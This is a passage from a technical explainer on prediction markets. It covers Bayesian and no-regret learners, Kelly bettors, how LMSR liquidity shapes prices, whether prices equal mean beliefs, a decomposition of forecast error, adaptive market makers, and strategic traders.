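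The Bayesian's advantage disappears if her list leaves out the true model, even if one of her models is very close. Her regret then grows in proportion to the number of events, and any no-regret learner eventually takes all her money, though this can be slow. In one simulation, the true chance was 0.7, and the closest model on the Bayesian's list was 0.8. Her rival used a standard no-regret algorithm with 0.7 among its options. The Bayesian held at least half the money for about half of the first 10,000 rounds, but by the second half of the million-round simulation her rival had almost all of it.

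Even when the list is complete, a single change in the true probabilities can leave a Bayesian with regret proportional to the number of events, as Easley and colleagues proved. Wealth in a Kelly market follows Bayes' rule, so the market has the same weakness. In the earlier example with traders who believe 0.8 and 0.3, if the true chance is 0.8 for 100 events and then drops to 0.3, the second trader needs about 92 more events to catch up, and the price stays near 0.8 for most of that time. With real money she might never catch up, because her $50 would typically shrink to less than a cent within the first 18 events.

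For a single learner, Easley and colleagues suggest adding 1/t² to the weight of every model after round t, so that no model's weight becomes too small to recover. With high probability, the regret stays below a constant if the true probabilities never change, and it grows only logarithmically if they change a fixed number of times. A market could imitate this by paying a small sum into every trader's account after each event. Staking less than the Kelly amount also leaves more money with traders who are currently wrong, so the price in the simulation with cautious bettors, though volatile, would adapt faster if the true chance changed.

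## Which distribution the price settles on

While a market is open, nobody knows the result, so no money has yet moved from poor forecasters to good ones. The price can reflect only what traders believe and how they bet. Suppose half the traders give Yes a 0.9 chance and the other half give it 0.6. Depending on their budgets and attitudes to risk, the price can settle at 0.60, 0.75 or 0.786, or never settle.

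### A stream of new traders

Frongillo, Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Interpreting prediction markets*, studied a market maker that serves one trader per round, drawn at random from a fixed population. The trader sees the posted price and places an order that depends on the price, her belief and her wealth. The market maker adds the order to the shares it has sold and posts a new price. The model simplifies the mathematics by having the trader pay the posted price for her whole order.

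Suppose the traders are Kelly bettors again. At a price of m, a trader with wealth W and belief p then has a net demand for Yes shares of

W(p − m)/[m(1 − m)]

If her belief p were right, the expected log loss of the price m would be −p log m − (1 − p) log(1 − m). The derivative of W times this loss with respect to m equals minus her order, so her trade moves the price in the direction that reduces the loss.

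Stochastic gradient descent takes each step against the slope for one randomly chosen case, which is right only on average. Stochastic mirror descent does the same in different coordinates: it converts the current point into the new coordinates, takes the step there and converts the result back. Equivalently, the next point is the x that minimises

slope × x + D(x, m),

where D, the Bregman divergence of R, acts as a penalty for moving far from m.

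In a cost-function market, the other coordinates are shares. The market maker starts from the number of shares that corresponds to m, adds the order and uses the cost function to convert the total back into a price. Frongillo and colleagues proved that with Kelly bettors this update is exactly stochastic mirror descent on the traders' wealth-weighted average log loss. If wealth and belief are unrelated, that average is lowest at the mean belief, which is 0.75 in the example.

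The market where 60% of people bought Yes and 40% bought No regardless of the price did not have this log loss. The market maker here updates its prices in the same way, but the traders respond to the price, and their response turns a linear loss on orders into a log loss on beliefs. The logarithm comes from the traders' preferences, so the result also holds for cost functions other than the LMSR's.

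The price still moves because traders arrive one at a time. Suppose each trader has $10 and the price is 0.75. A trader who believes the probability is 0.9 buys 8 Yes shares, and one who believes it is 0.6 buys 8 No shares. These orders cancel on average, but each one moves the price when it arrives.

| b in an LMSR | Price after the 0.9 trader | Price after the 0.6 trader | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
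| 10 | 0.870 | 0.574 | 0.722 |
| 100 | 0.765 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| 1,000 | 0.7515 | 0.7485 | 0.750 |

If b is fixed, the steps never shrink, and the price fluctuates for as long as new traders arrive.

The last column illustrates another of the paper's theorems, which covers more than Kelly bettors. The resting point is the price from which the expected change is zero. As traders' wealth becomes small relative to the market's liquidity, the resting point approaches the market-clearing price. This is because a small order moves the price in proportion to its size, so the expected change is zero exactly when Yes and No orders cancel on average. With b = 10, the orders are too large for the price to move in proportion. It falls further after a No purchase than it rises after a Yes purchase, so the resting point is below 0.75.

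The theorem has four conditions:

- Traders' wealth has an upper limit.
- Nobody buys more when the price goes up.
- Nobody can lose more than she has.
- A trader's wealth affects the size of her order unless the price equals her belief.

Traders whose orders don't depend on wealth don't meet the last condition, but the same reasoning applies if their orders become small for some other reason.

Frongillo and colleagues simulated Kelly bettors betting on a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. Each trader had seen six flips and combined them with a prior centred on 0.5. In an LMSR with b = 10, the price was far from the equilibrium after almost all of the 2,000 trades, but the average of all prices so far stayed close to the traders' mean belief. They therefore recommend averaging the prices to get a forecast.

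They also suggest raising b in proportion to the square root of the number of trades, the same rate that the √T regret bound requires. Even the averaged price would approach 0.586 rather than 0.6, because every trader's prior pulls her belief towards 0.5 and averaging doesn't undo that.

### Different preferences, different averages

The mean belief is the resting point only because Kelly bettors have log utility. Consider traders with exponential utility instead, who value an amount of money x at −e^(−x/τ). The number τ is a trader's risk tolerance in dollars. At a price of m, she wants to hold

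τ [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(m/(1 − m))]

Yes shares. Her demand depends on the gap between two log-odds, and her wealth plays no part.

A belief of 0.9 has log-odds of log 9 = 2.197, and a belief of 0.6 has log-odds of log 1.5 = 0.405. If the two traders have the same risk tolerance, their demands cancel when the log-odds of the price equal the average, 1.301, which corresponds to a price of 0.786. With τ = $100, the first trader holds about 90 Yes shares and the second holds about 90 No shares.

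Another common assumption is constant relative risk aversion, under which an extra dollar is worth wealth^(−γ) to a trader. Log utility has γ = 1, and a risk-neutral trader has γ = 0. The table compares the prices for the same two beliefs, and all but the last are market-clearing prices.

| Traders | Price |
| --- | --- |
| Exponential utility, equal risk tolerance | 0.786 |
| Relative risk aversion of 3, equal wealth | 0.773 |
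| Log utility, equal wealth | 0.750 |
| Risk-neutral, equal limited budgets | 0.600 |
| Risk-neutral, unlimited money, in an LMSR | 0.600 or 0.900, whichever trader came last |

Risk-neutral traders spend their whole budget on whichever side looks favourable. At a price of 0.75, a dollar buys 1.33 Yes shares or 4 No shares, so the trader betting on No buys far more shares than the trader betting on Yes. The price has to fall to 0.60, where the second trader is indifferent to how much she bets.

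In the last row, each trader moves the price all the way to her belief and erases what the previous trader did. Abernethy and colleagues, in the same paper that studied budgets carried between markets, conclude that such a market doesn't meaningfully aggregate beliefs. Aggregation can still happen if the traders do it themselves. Suppose each trader has a private sample of the same size and treats the current price as the average of the n samples before hers. She then moves the price to

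(n × current price + average of her own sample)/(n + 1),

and the final price weights every sample equally. To do this she has to know n, so the paper recommends that the market display the number of trades so far.

The two main averages of traders' beliefs, the mean and the average of log-odds, minimise different quantities. Let KL(p, r) be the extra log loss that a forecaster expects from reporting r when the true probability is p. The mean is the price m that minimises the sum of KL(pᵢ, m) over the traders' beliefs pᵢ, while the average of log-odds gives the price that minimises the sum of KL(m, pᵢ). A market that settles on either average can therefore be a good learner, but the two prices can differ when the traders disagree.

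Hu and Storkey's theorem about what a market as a whole optimises applies to traders who minimise a risk measure. A risk measure puts a dollar figure on the risk of a position, and that figure falls by one dollar when the trader receives one dollar in cash. *Risk Dynamics in Trade Networks* (2014) represents such a market as a star-shaped network with the market maker in the centre, where each trade minimises the combined risk of the market maker and one trader.

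### Does the price equal the mean belief?

A prediction market's price can be far from the traders' mean belief, as Manski (2005) showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*. People who read a price of 0.70 as "the market thinks there is a 70% chance" usually have something like that mean in mind.

He assumed a large population of risk-neutral traders with limited budgets, each too small to affect the price, whose budgets are unrelated to their beliefs. Anyone who believes more than m spends everything on Yes shares and gets 1/m of them per dollar. Everyone else gets 1/(1 − m) No shares per dollar. Each Yes share needs a matching No share, so

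(share of traders above m)/m = (share of traders below m)/(1 − m).

The two shares add up to 1, which leaves

m = share of traders whose belief is higher than m.

If the price settles at 0.33, only a third of the traders can believe it is too low, because each of them buys twice as many shares as a trader who believes it is too high. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9, the price settles at 0.692, below the mean belief of 0.75.

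A price of m implies only that the mean belief is between m² and 2m − m². The mean is lowest when a fraction m of the traders believe slightly more than m and the rest are certain of No. It is highest when a fraction m are certain of Yes and the rest believe slightly less than m. A price of 0.50 is therefore consistent with any mean between 0.25 and 0.75, while a price of 0.95 puts the mean between about 0.90 and 1.00.

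Learning from the price doesn't necessarily help. If traders move their beliefs part of the way towards the price, everyone stays on the same side of it and bets as before, so the price doesn't change. If budgets and beliefs are related, the condition still holds when stated in dollars instead of traders.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that Manski had analysed the worst case. Risk-neutral traders bet everything on the smallest disagreement with the price, whereas risk-averse traders bet more when they disagree more. With log utility, the bet is proportional to the disagreement, and the price equals the mean belief if wealth and belief are unrelated. (If they are related, it equals the wealth-weighted mean from the Kelly market.)

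The price also equals the mean belief if demand depends only on the difference between belief and price, with equal and opposite differences producing equal and opposite bets, and if beliefs are spread symmetrically around their mean. A price near 0.50 is therefore a fairly safe guide to the mean belief when opinion is evenly divided.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated the gap between the price and the mean belief for other cases. When beliefs were spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was usually within one point of the mean, except when traders were risk-neutral. The gap grew when they doubled the range, but it was generally very small for prices between 0.20 and 0.80. Traders less risk-averse than log utility pull the price towards 0.50. When traders are more risk-averse, people with extreme beliefs account for more of the betting, which pushes the price towards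 0 or 1. This is why the price in the table above rises from 0.750 to 0.773 when relative risk aversion rises from 1 to 3.

They also looked for evidence of how widely real beliefs vary:

- On the eve of the 2004 American presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost $0.55, and polls found that about 62% of people thought he was more likely to win. Depending on the assumed preferences and the shape of the distribution of beliefs, these two facts imply a mean belief between 0.542 and 0.586.
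- In a free contest, about 1,320 people per game estimated the chances of American football teams, and the contest scored them with a quadratic rule. Real-money market prices for the same games were close to the mean and the median of these estimates. Where they differed, the prices were further from 0.50.
- In a survey of American consumers, the average person gave a 31% chance that a share fund would rise by at least 10% in a year, but answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared these beliefs with a price they had estimated from stock options.

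The evidence is indirect because the people who reported their beliefs weren't the people who set the prices. The best-fitting relative risk aversion was about 5 for football and 1 or 2 for shares. Wolfers and Zitzewitz call the results suggestive, but the data fit Manski's model of risk-neutral traders poorly.

His general point still holds after the reply. Wolfers and Zitzewitz's own calculations show that the price depends on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk together. The calculations also give a reason to expect a small gap when people broadly agree and the price isn't near 0 or 1. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) accordingly describes Kalshi's prices as market-implied beliefs, which also contain risk premia, fees and the effects of thin trading.

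Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called the question a red herring. Supporters of prediction markets claim that prices forecast events well, and Manski had neither disputed this nor offered a better way to combine people's information. This is a fair defence of using the prices, but it doesn't explain why they are accurate. An explanation has to show what the price averages and then why that average should be close to the truth. Wolfers and Zitzewitz give one argument for the second step, which is that if each belief is the truth plus independent, normally distributed noise, the mean belief uses all the traders' information efficiently.

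### When the same traders return

The price in Frongillo and colleagues' model fluctuates because every trader arrives with no shares and is ready to place a full-sized bet. A trader who already owns Yes shares has less reason to buy more. Abernethy and colleagues proved that a trader with exponential utility and risk tolerance τ who holds h Yes shares trades as if she held none and her log-odds for Yes were lower by h/τ.

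An LMSR market maker is equivalent to a bettor with exponential utility, so it acts as one more trader, with risk tolerance b and the starting price as its belief. Suppose b = 100, the price starts at 0.50, and two traders with τ = $100 take turns.

| Number of trades | Price if the 0.9 trader goes first | Price if the 0.6 trader goes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.551 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.769 |
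| 3 | 0.716 | 0.668 |
| 4 | 0.698 | 0.721 |
| Limit | 0.704 | 0.704 |

After each trader has traded once, the price depends heavily on the order in which they traded. Chakraborty and Das proved in *Market Scoring Rules Act As Opinion Pools For Risk-Averse Agents* that, under mild conditions, a risk-averse trader moves the price to a point between the old price and the trader's belief. Here the new price is halfway between the two in log-odds, so if each trader traded only once, the latest trader's belief would always have half the weight.

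If the traders keep returning, the sequence stops mattering. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, proved that with exponential utility the price converges to the same limit for any sequence in which every trader returns infinitely often. In a two-outcome LMSR, the limit is

log-odds of the price = [b × log-odds of the starting price + Σᵢ τᵢ × log-odds of trader i's belief] / (b + Σᵢ τᵢ).

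This is the market-maker equilibrium price, at which nobody wants to trade further. Removing the market maker's terms from the formula gives the market-clearing price, which is 0.786 for the two traders above. The starting price of 0.50 pulls the limit below that, to 0.775 with b = 10, 0.704 with b = 100 and 0.554 with b = 1,000. A sponsor who raises b to reduce the fluctuations therefore also gives more weight to the starting price, which may contain no information.

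*A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (2017) identifies randomised block-coordinate descent as the learning algorithm when traders return at random and keep their holdings. This algorithm lowers a shared objective by changing one trader's holdings at a time. Each step finds that trader's best position given everyone else's, so no sampling noise keeps the price moving once no trader can improve their position.

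Yu and colleagues prove convergence for risk-averse traders in general, and also prove that in the limit no trader can become better off without making another worse off. But the limit can depend on the sequence of trades. With exponential utility and the other risk measures they study, a trader's cash doesn't affect what she wants to hold, but with constant relative risk aversion it does. A trader who arrives early gets different prices from one who arrives late, so she ends up with different wealth and then places different bets for the rest of the market.

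In Yu and colleagues' example, two traders bet on three outcomes. One assigns them probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the other assigns 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The market maker starts with $5, sets equal initial prices, and has the same risk aversion as the traders. The table shows the limiting price of the first outcome.

| Wealth of the two traders | Relative risk aversion | First trader starts | Second trader starts |
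| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 and $10 | 0.5 | 0.4044 | 0.4045 |
| $10 and $10 | 0.3 | 0.3959 | 0.4004 |
| $8 and $12 | 0.5 | 0.4436 | 0.4440 |
| $8 and $12 | 0.3 | 0.4449 | 0.4800 |

The dependence is negligible at a risk aversion of 0.5 but reaches 3.5 percentage points at 0.3, which is closer to the risk-neutral case where the last trader sets the final price. For the same reason, news that changes everyone's beliefs can lead to a different final price if it arrives late instead of early.

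Having many traders mostly removes this problem. Yu and colleagues proved that if traders' beliefs and wealth are independent draws from one distribution, and each trader is equally likely to come next, the limiting price approaches a constant as the number of traders grows. That constant still depends on the traders' attitude to risk, so the price becomes reproducible but need not equal the mean belief.

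The market maker's wealth also affects the price in this setting. When Yu and colleagues raised that wealth from $5 to $100 in a simulation with 50 traders and three outcomes, the price moved towards the market maker's own belief of 1/3. This effect is weaker when the traders' consensus is far from that belief.

In *Belief Aggregation with Automated Market Makers*, Sethi and Vaughan (2016) found that a simple average approximates the price an LMSR settles on. The average weights each trader's belief by their budget and counts the starting price as one more belief, weighted by the market maker's worst-case loss. In 100 simulated markets, each with five log-utility traders, this average differed from the final price by 0.009 on average. Leaving out the starting price increased the error to 0.023. When the average was close to 0 or 1, the final price was even closer.

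Because of the starting price, the market price can even converge to a value outside the range of the traders' beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, the traders' beliefs are 0.55 and 0.40, the market opens at 0.64, and the price converges to 0.558. The sponsor chose the starting price and b, so if it also knows the traders' budgets, it can roughly correct for this by putting the final price into the approximation and solving for the traders' average belief.

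## How far the price is from the truth after finitely many trades

The limits in the last section describe markets that stay open until nobody wants to trade. A real market closes after some number of trades, and its sponsor wants to know how far the last price may be from the truth. *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* splits that distance into three parts and works out how two of them depend on b.

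### Three parts of one error

The true probability minus the current price is the sum of three differences:

| Part | Difference | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling error | True probability − market-clearing price | There are only so many traders, and each has a noisy belief |
| Market-maker bias | Market-clearing price − market-maker equilibrium price | The market maker takes part in the trading |
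| Convergence error | Market-maker equilibrium price − current price | Trading has not finished |

Suppose the true probability is 0.85, traders would settle on 0.90 without a market maker and 0.88 with one, and the latest price is 0.86. The three parts of the error, measured as truth minus price, are −0.05, +0.02 and +0.02, for a total of −0.01. Parts with opposite signs can cancel, so a price close to the truth doesn't prove that each part is small.

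The split itself is only arithmetic. To say how large the parts are, the paper needs a model of the traders:

- Each trader has exponential utility with a fixed risk tolerance τ, the inverse of her risk aversion.
- Her belief belongs to an exponential family, a class of distributions described by a few parameters. With one contract per outcome, this allows any belief that gives every outcome a positive probability. With two outcomes, the parameter is the log-odds.
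- Beliefs never change, so nobody learns from the price.
- In each round, one trader drawn at random makes the trade that suits her best at that moment. She keeps her shares and may come back.

The results on bias and convergence also hold for traders who minimise a risk measure.

### Sampling error and the number of traders

With these traders, the log-odds of the market-clearing price are the average of the traders' log-odds, weighted by risk tolerance. The sampling error with n traders is of order 1/√n if their beliefs are independent, are right on average and have limited noise, and if their risk tolerances stay within fixed limits. Suppose the true chance is 0.80, all traders are equally risk-tolerant, and their log-odds have a standard deviation of 1. The typical error in the market-clearing price is then about 3 percentage points with 25 traders and about 0.3 points with 2,500.

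Unequal risk tolerances make the crowd smaller than it looks. The paper defines an effective number of traders,

(Σᵢ τᵢ)² / Σᵢ τᵢ².

If nine traders each have a tolerance of $1 and the tenth has $10, the square of the summed tolerances divided by the sum of their squares is 19²/109, or about 3.3. The tenth trader's noise gets more than half the weight in the average.

"Right on average" means that the average of the traders' log-odds is right. If traders had other preferences, the market-clearing price would be a different average of the same beliefs. According to the paper's appendix, that price may differ from the truth no matter how many traders there are.

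### The market maker's bias

For an LMSR with two outcomes, the equilibrium formula in the last section gives the bias exactly. If the market starts at 0.50, the starting log-odds are zero and drop out. Write A for the sum of the τᵢ, ℓ̄ for the log-odds of the market-clearing price and ℓ for those of the equilibrium price. Then

ℓ = A/(A + b) × ℓ̄.

The market maker shrinks the log-odds towards zero, which pulls the price towards 0.50. If A = 10 and the market-clearing price is 0.90, the LMSR price settles at 0.88 when b = 1 and at 0.75 when b = 10.

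For small b, the bias in the price is approximately

(b/A) × p(1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the market-clearing price. With b = 1 the approximation gives 0.0198, and the exact bias is 0.0195. The bias is zero at p = 0.50, where the starting price agrees with the traders, and largest near 0.82 and 0.18, where it is about 0.22 b/A. The paper proves the general version: for any sufficiently smooth cost function, the bias is a constant times b, plus a remainder of order b².

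### Reading b as the weight of a prior

Since the LMSR acts like one more trader, its starting price works as a prior, and b sets the prior's weight. If there are ten traders who each have a risk tolerance of $1, starting the price at 0.50 with b = 10 has the same effect as adding ten more such traders who believe the probability is 0.50.

This makes "bias" a slightly misleading word, since the paper measures it from the market-clearing price, which is itself noisy when there are few traders. A prior can offset some of that noise. Suppose those ten traders have independent log-odds with a standard deviation of 2. The table gives the mean squared error of the settled price, in log-odds.

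| True probability | b close to 0 | b = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.31 |

The larger b removes about two thirds of the error if the truth is close to the starting price, but more than triples the error if it isn't. This gives a sponsor with good grounds for its starting price a reason to choose a larger b, but not a sponsor that starts every market at 0.50 for lack of a better idea.

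A sponsor that knows A can also undo the shrinkage by multiplying the log-odds of the final price by (A + b)/A. In the example with A = b = 10, this turns 0.75 back into 0.90. In this model the correction is exact once the price has settled, but before then it also magnifies the remaining convergence error.

### How fast the price settles

A small b reduces the bias but makes the price converge more slowly, even though it lets a single trade move the price a long way. In log-odds, a trader with tolerance τ who arrives with no shares moves the price a fraction τ/(τ + b) of the way to her belief. If her tolerance is $1, she believes the probability is 0.90, and the price is 0.50, she raises the price to 0.88 when b = 0.1 but only to 0.55 when b = 10.

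But the traders' holdings have to settle. The trader needs only 0.2 shares to make that large move when b = 0.1, but 2 shares to make the small move when b = 10. A trader who owns only 0.2 shares still wants to trade almost as much as before, so when someone else moves the price away, she moves it back. The price goes back and forth between the traders' beliefs until they have slowly built up positions as large as they want.

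The paper proves that the expected squared error eventually shrinks with each trade by a factor of 1 − Θ(b), meaning 1 minus an amount roughly proportional to b when b is small. For an LMSR with equally risk-tolerant traders, the factor is about

1 − 2b/A.

The bias is proportional to b/A, and the number of trades needed to settle is proportional to A/b. Halving the bias therefore roughly doubles the number of trades.

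Consider ten traders with a tolerance of $1 each, whose log-odds average 2.20 (a market-clearing price of 0.90) with a standard deviation of 1. The last three columns show how far the log-odds of the price typically are from 2.20, counting both bias and convergence error. (The figures are root mean squares over all random orders of arrival.)

| b | Price in the limit | After 10 trades | After 100 trades | After 1,000 trades |
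| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.898 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

At a price near 0.90, an error of 0.20 is about two percentage points. Of the three values of b, 1 is best after 10 or 100 trades and 0.1 is best after 1,000.

Raising b speeds up convergence only to a point. Shrinking the convergence error tenfold takes about 270 trades with b = 0.1, 65 with b = 1 and 45 with b = 10, but still about 44 with b = 100. At that point, the remaining delay comes from waiting for each trader to take a turn. A given trader sits out each trade with probability 0.9, and the price can't reflect her belief until she has traded.

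The paper's simulation had ten traders with a risk aversion of 1 and five outcomes, one with a true probability of 0.92 and the others with 0.02 each. The results are averages over 20 random trading sequences. After few trades, larger values of b gave a lower combined bias and convergence error. As trades accumulated, the best b fell, and with a small b the combined error approached zero. The formula for the bias was fairly accurate even at moderate values of b, and the squared error shrank at a steady rate almost from the first trade. Runs with all outcomes equally likely gave similar results.

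These runs test the formulas for bias and convergence but leave out sampling error. In the main setting, the noise in each outcome's parameter had a standard deviation of 5. Averaging ten such beliefs leaves a standard error of 1.6, or a factor of almost five in an outcome's relative weight. Even a price that had converged perfectly could have been far from the true 0.92.

### Choosing b

The bias depends on b/A and the settling time on A/b, which is a reason to set b in proportion to A. At given prices, a trader with exponential utility spends an amount proportional to her risk tolerance, so A measures how much money the traders are willing to put in. If the number of similar traders doubles, the sponsor can double b and keep the bias the same, but doubling b also doubles the worst-case loss.

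Only the ratio matters in this model, so varying b is equivalent to varying the traders' resources. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016) used a similar equivalence in its experiments, which held b at 150 and varied each trader's budget.

The best b also depends on the expected number of trades, t. The bias is proportional to b/A and the convergence error decays exponentially in tb/A, so the b that best balances them falls roughly as (log t)/t. The √T regret bound, by contrast, requires a growing b, which Frongillo and colleagues also recommend.

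This result differs from that of Frongillo and colleagues because the two models assume different traders. Their traders are always new, so the price can settle only if b grows. Here the same n people return, and once their holdings have made the price settle, a large b only adds bias. A sponsor who expects 10,000 trades therefore needs to know whether they will come from 10,000 people or from 50. The regret bound doesn't depend on this, because it takes the orders as given.

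If the sponsor knows A, it can avoid much of the trade-off by choosing a large b and correcting the final price. In the table, b = 10 has an error of 1.10 after 100 trades, nearly all of it bias. The correction reduces the error to about 0.004, far below the 0.20 for b = 1. But the worst-case loss is $6.93, compared with $0.69 for b = 1, and some of the bias returns if the sponsor guesses A wrong. Yu and colleagues advise sponsors to be careful when they trade accuracy for liquidity, and their results for other utility functions give no single formula to invert for such a correction.

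The sponsor's budget often determines b before other considerations do. A sponsor who can afford to lose at most B dollars on an LMSR with N equally likely outcomes has to keep b at or below B/log N. *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities* (Dudík, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a market on the S&P 500 index, priced to the cent, with 524,288 outcomes. If the sponsor can lose $1,000, b can be at most 76 in that market, compared with 1,443 for a question with two outcomes.

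One remedy is to run several LMSRs on coarser and finer versions of the same question, each with its own b, while the market maker removes inconsistencies between their prices. If b is small enough in the finer markets, the market maker's total loss stays bounded however finely the question is divided. In simulations, a combination of two levels converged almost as fast as a coarse market on the coarse question and almost as fast as a fine market on the fine question, whichever kind of information the traders had.

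### One LMSR or a separate market for each outcome

A sponsor forecasting a five-candidate election could run one LMSR on all five candidates or a separate Yes-or-No market for each. Separate markets are simpler, but their Yes prices need not sum to 1. The single LMSR's prices always do, so one might expect it to forecast better.

*A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* finds little difference between separate markets and the LMSR. At the same small b, the separate markets have between one and about two times the bias of the LMSR. If the sponsor sets the two values of b so that the biases match, each design eventually needs at most about twice as many trades as the other to reach the same convergence error. When simulated traders could trade only one randomly chosen contract at a time, the two designs converged at practically the same speed.

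The reason is that the traders do the work. Five separate markets that open at 0.50 have prices adding up to 2.50. Every trader in the model has consistent beliefs, so each one sells whatever is too expensive, and the prices soon sum to roughly 1. The sponsor pays for this service. With matched biases and N outcomes, the worst-case loss is b log N for the LMSR and at least b(N/2) log 2 for the separate markets. With b = 100, the comparison looks like this:

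| Outcomes | One LMSR | Separate markets, at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | $161 | $173 |
| 20 | $300 | $693 |
| 100 | $461 | $3,466 |

(The paper says that the separate markets always lose more. Its bound shows this only from five outcomes up, since with three it gives 1.04b against 1.10b.)

The result may not hold for traders with inconsistent beliefs, or for traders who each know about only one or two candidates. The paper cites experimental evidence that the LMSR has an additional advantage in such cases, and leaves them to future work.

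### Letting the market adjust its own liquidity

All these rules require the sponsor to know in advance how many people will trade, how much they will risk and how often they will return. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) points out that this makes a fixed b hard to use on platforms where users create many different markets. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* argues that an automated market maker is worth its subsidy while traders are scarce, and that an order book can replace it once there are enough.

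News is another reason to adjust the market maker, because when traders' beliefs change, the equilibrium moves and the convergence error jumps. *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail, 2010) compares the LMSR with a Bayesian market maker, which infers its prices from the information in trades. In the experiments, people traded on a random walk that they watched on a screen. At comparable liquidity, the Bayesian market maker had steadier prices and a lower expected loss, but its worst-case loss is unbounded. The paper concludes that any market maker has to balance quick adaptation to shocks against convergence in calm periods.

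Nueve and colleagues designed their mixture of cost functions for such changing conditions. It combines M candidates C₁, …, C_M, for instance LMSRs with different values of b, into

C(q) = (1/β) log Σₖ wₖ e^(βCₖ(q)).

The weights wₖ are positive and sum to 1, and β > 0 sets how strongly the mixture favours the candidate with the highest Cₖ(q). The mixture's prices are weighted averages of the candidates' prices. A learning algorithm updates the weights after every trade.

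Changing the cost function during trading can let traders make a sure profit. Suppose a market jumped from b = 100 to b = 10 before anyone had bought a share. C would drop from $69.31 to $6.93, and under the usual payment rule, a trader who placed an empty order would collect the $62.38 difference. The market rules out such profits by charging a fee equal to the largest amount by which the update lowers C at any list of shares. With this fee, the sponsor's loss also stays bounded. For a mixture of these two LMSRs with β = 1, starting with no shares sold, the loss is at most about $70.

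A trader may have to pay the fee even if she did nothing to cause it. If the same jump happened after traders had bought 50 Yes shares, C would drop by only $47.34, and whoever traded next would pay an extra $15.04. The paper's algorithm makes smaller changes, but a fee that doesn't depend on the size of an order still makes very small trades unprofitable. A trader who disagrees only slightly with the price then doesn't trade, so the price doesn't reflect her information.

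The learning algorithm scores each candidate on the latest order's price impact and on liability, and lower is better for both. (The score subtracts the candidates' average impact, which doesn't affect their ranking.) Liability is what the sponsor would lose under that candidate if the worst outcome happened now. Two successive purchases of 50 Yes shares, starting from a price of 0.50, give these scores:

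| | b = 100 | b = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First order: price impact | $3.09 | $18.14 |
| First order: liability | $21.91 | $6.86 |
| Second order: price impact | $2.80 | $0.27 |
| Second order: liability | $37.99 | $6.93 |

If liability and price impact count equally, the candidate values of b tie after the first order, and b = 10 is clearly ahead after the second. This is why a run of orders in one direction lowers the market's liquidity. In the simulation, small orders that cancelled out raised liquidity again, because liability stayed near zero and only price impact mattered.

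The regret guarantee applies to this score, so it covers price impact and liability, not forecast accuracy. Average regret tends to zero if the candidates are clearly separated after an initial period, update costs remain under control, and the comparison sequence switches a limited number of times.

The score doesn't account for what the traders know, so it can't show when a lower b would reduce the forecast error. Lowering b reduces the pull towards 0.50, which might help if the buyers of the 100 Yes shares have good information, but would let the price move further in the wrong direction if they have all misread the same headline.

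### Errors that all the traders share

The result that sampling error falls as 1/√n assumes that traders' beliefs are independent and right on average. *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* explicitly excludes biased and correlated beliefs from its analysis. The three-part formula still holds for traders with such beliefs, since it is an identity, but the sampling error no longer has to shrink as n grows.

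Suppose the true chance is 0.80 and a misleading report adds 0.81 to every trader's log-odds. With a very large number of traders, the market-clearing price is then 0.90. More trading moves the current price closer to the equilibrium, and a smaller b moves the equilibrium closer to 0.90. These changes can remove the parts of the error that the sponsor controls, but not the 10 percentage points caused by the misleading report.

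Lowering b can even make the forecast worse. With A = 10 and b = 5.85, the equilibrium price in this example equals the true probability, 0.80, because the pull towards 0.50 happens to cancel the traders' mistake. If the sponsor lowered b to 1, the price would settle at 0.88. But the sponsor couldn't have picked 5.85 on purpose without knowing the size of the mistake, and if the report had misled traders towards 0.50 instead, the same b would have added to the error.

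Correlated mistakes have a similar effect even when they average out across events, because in any one market a thousand people who rely on the same source may contribute little more information than the source alone.

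## When traders hide, repeat or distort information

In most learning problems, the learner's predictions don't affect the data. Forecasting a 0.7 chance of rain, for example, doesn't change tomorrow's weather. Traders, however, see the price before they trade, and they know that other people will draw conclusions from their trades. Chen and Vaughan's regret bound still holds in this case, but step 4 of the argument may fail because it requires trades to reflect what people know.

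A market scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy for a trader who is risk-neutral, trades only once and has no outside stake in the price. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, prove that a trader who trades several times should still be honest on her last trade, when she has no later profits to protect. On her earlier trades, she may do better by hiding what she knows.

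### Two coins

A market can also fail when everyone is honest. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin and see only their own result. The contract pays $1 if the coins differ, and the price starts at 0.50.

Suppose Alice and Bob each see only their own fair coin, and a market puts the probability that the coins differ at 0.50. Whether Alice sees heads or tails, Bob's coin is equally likely to match hers or differ, so she agrees with the price. Bob agrees for the same reason, so neither has a reason to trade, and the price stays at 0.50 however often they come back. If they could talk, they would know whether the coins differ, and they could push the price almost to 0 or 1 and share nearly $69.31 in an LMSR with b = 100.

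Alice can't express what she knows by trading this contract. Suppose the sponsor instead ran an LMSR on all four combinations of heads and tails. Alice would then raise prices from 0.25 to 0.50 for the two combinations that include her result, and Bob could infer her result from the prices. Alice and Bob would each make about $69.31, whoever traded first. The sponsor's worst-case loss would double to 100 log 4 = $138.63.

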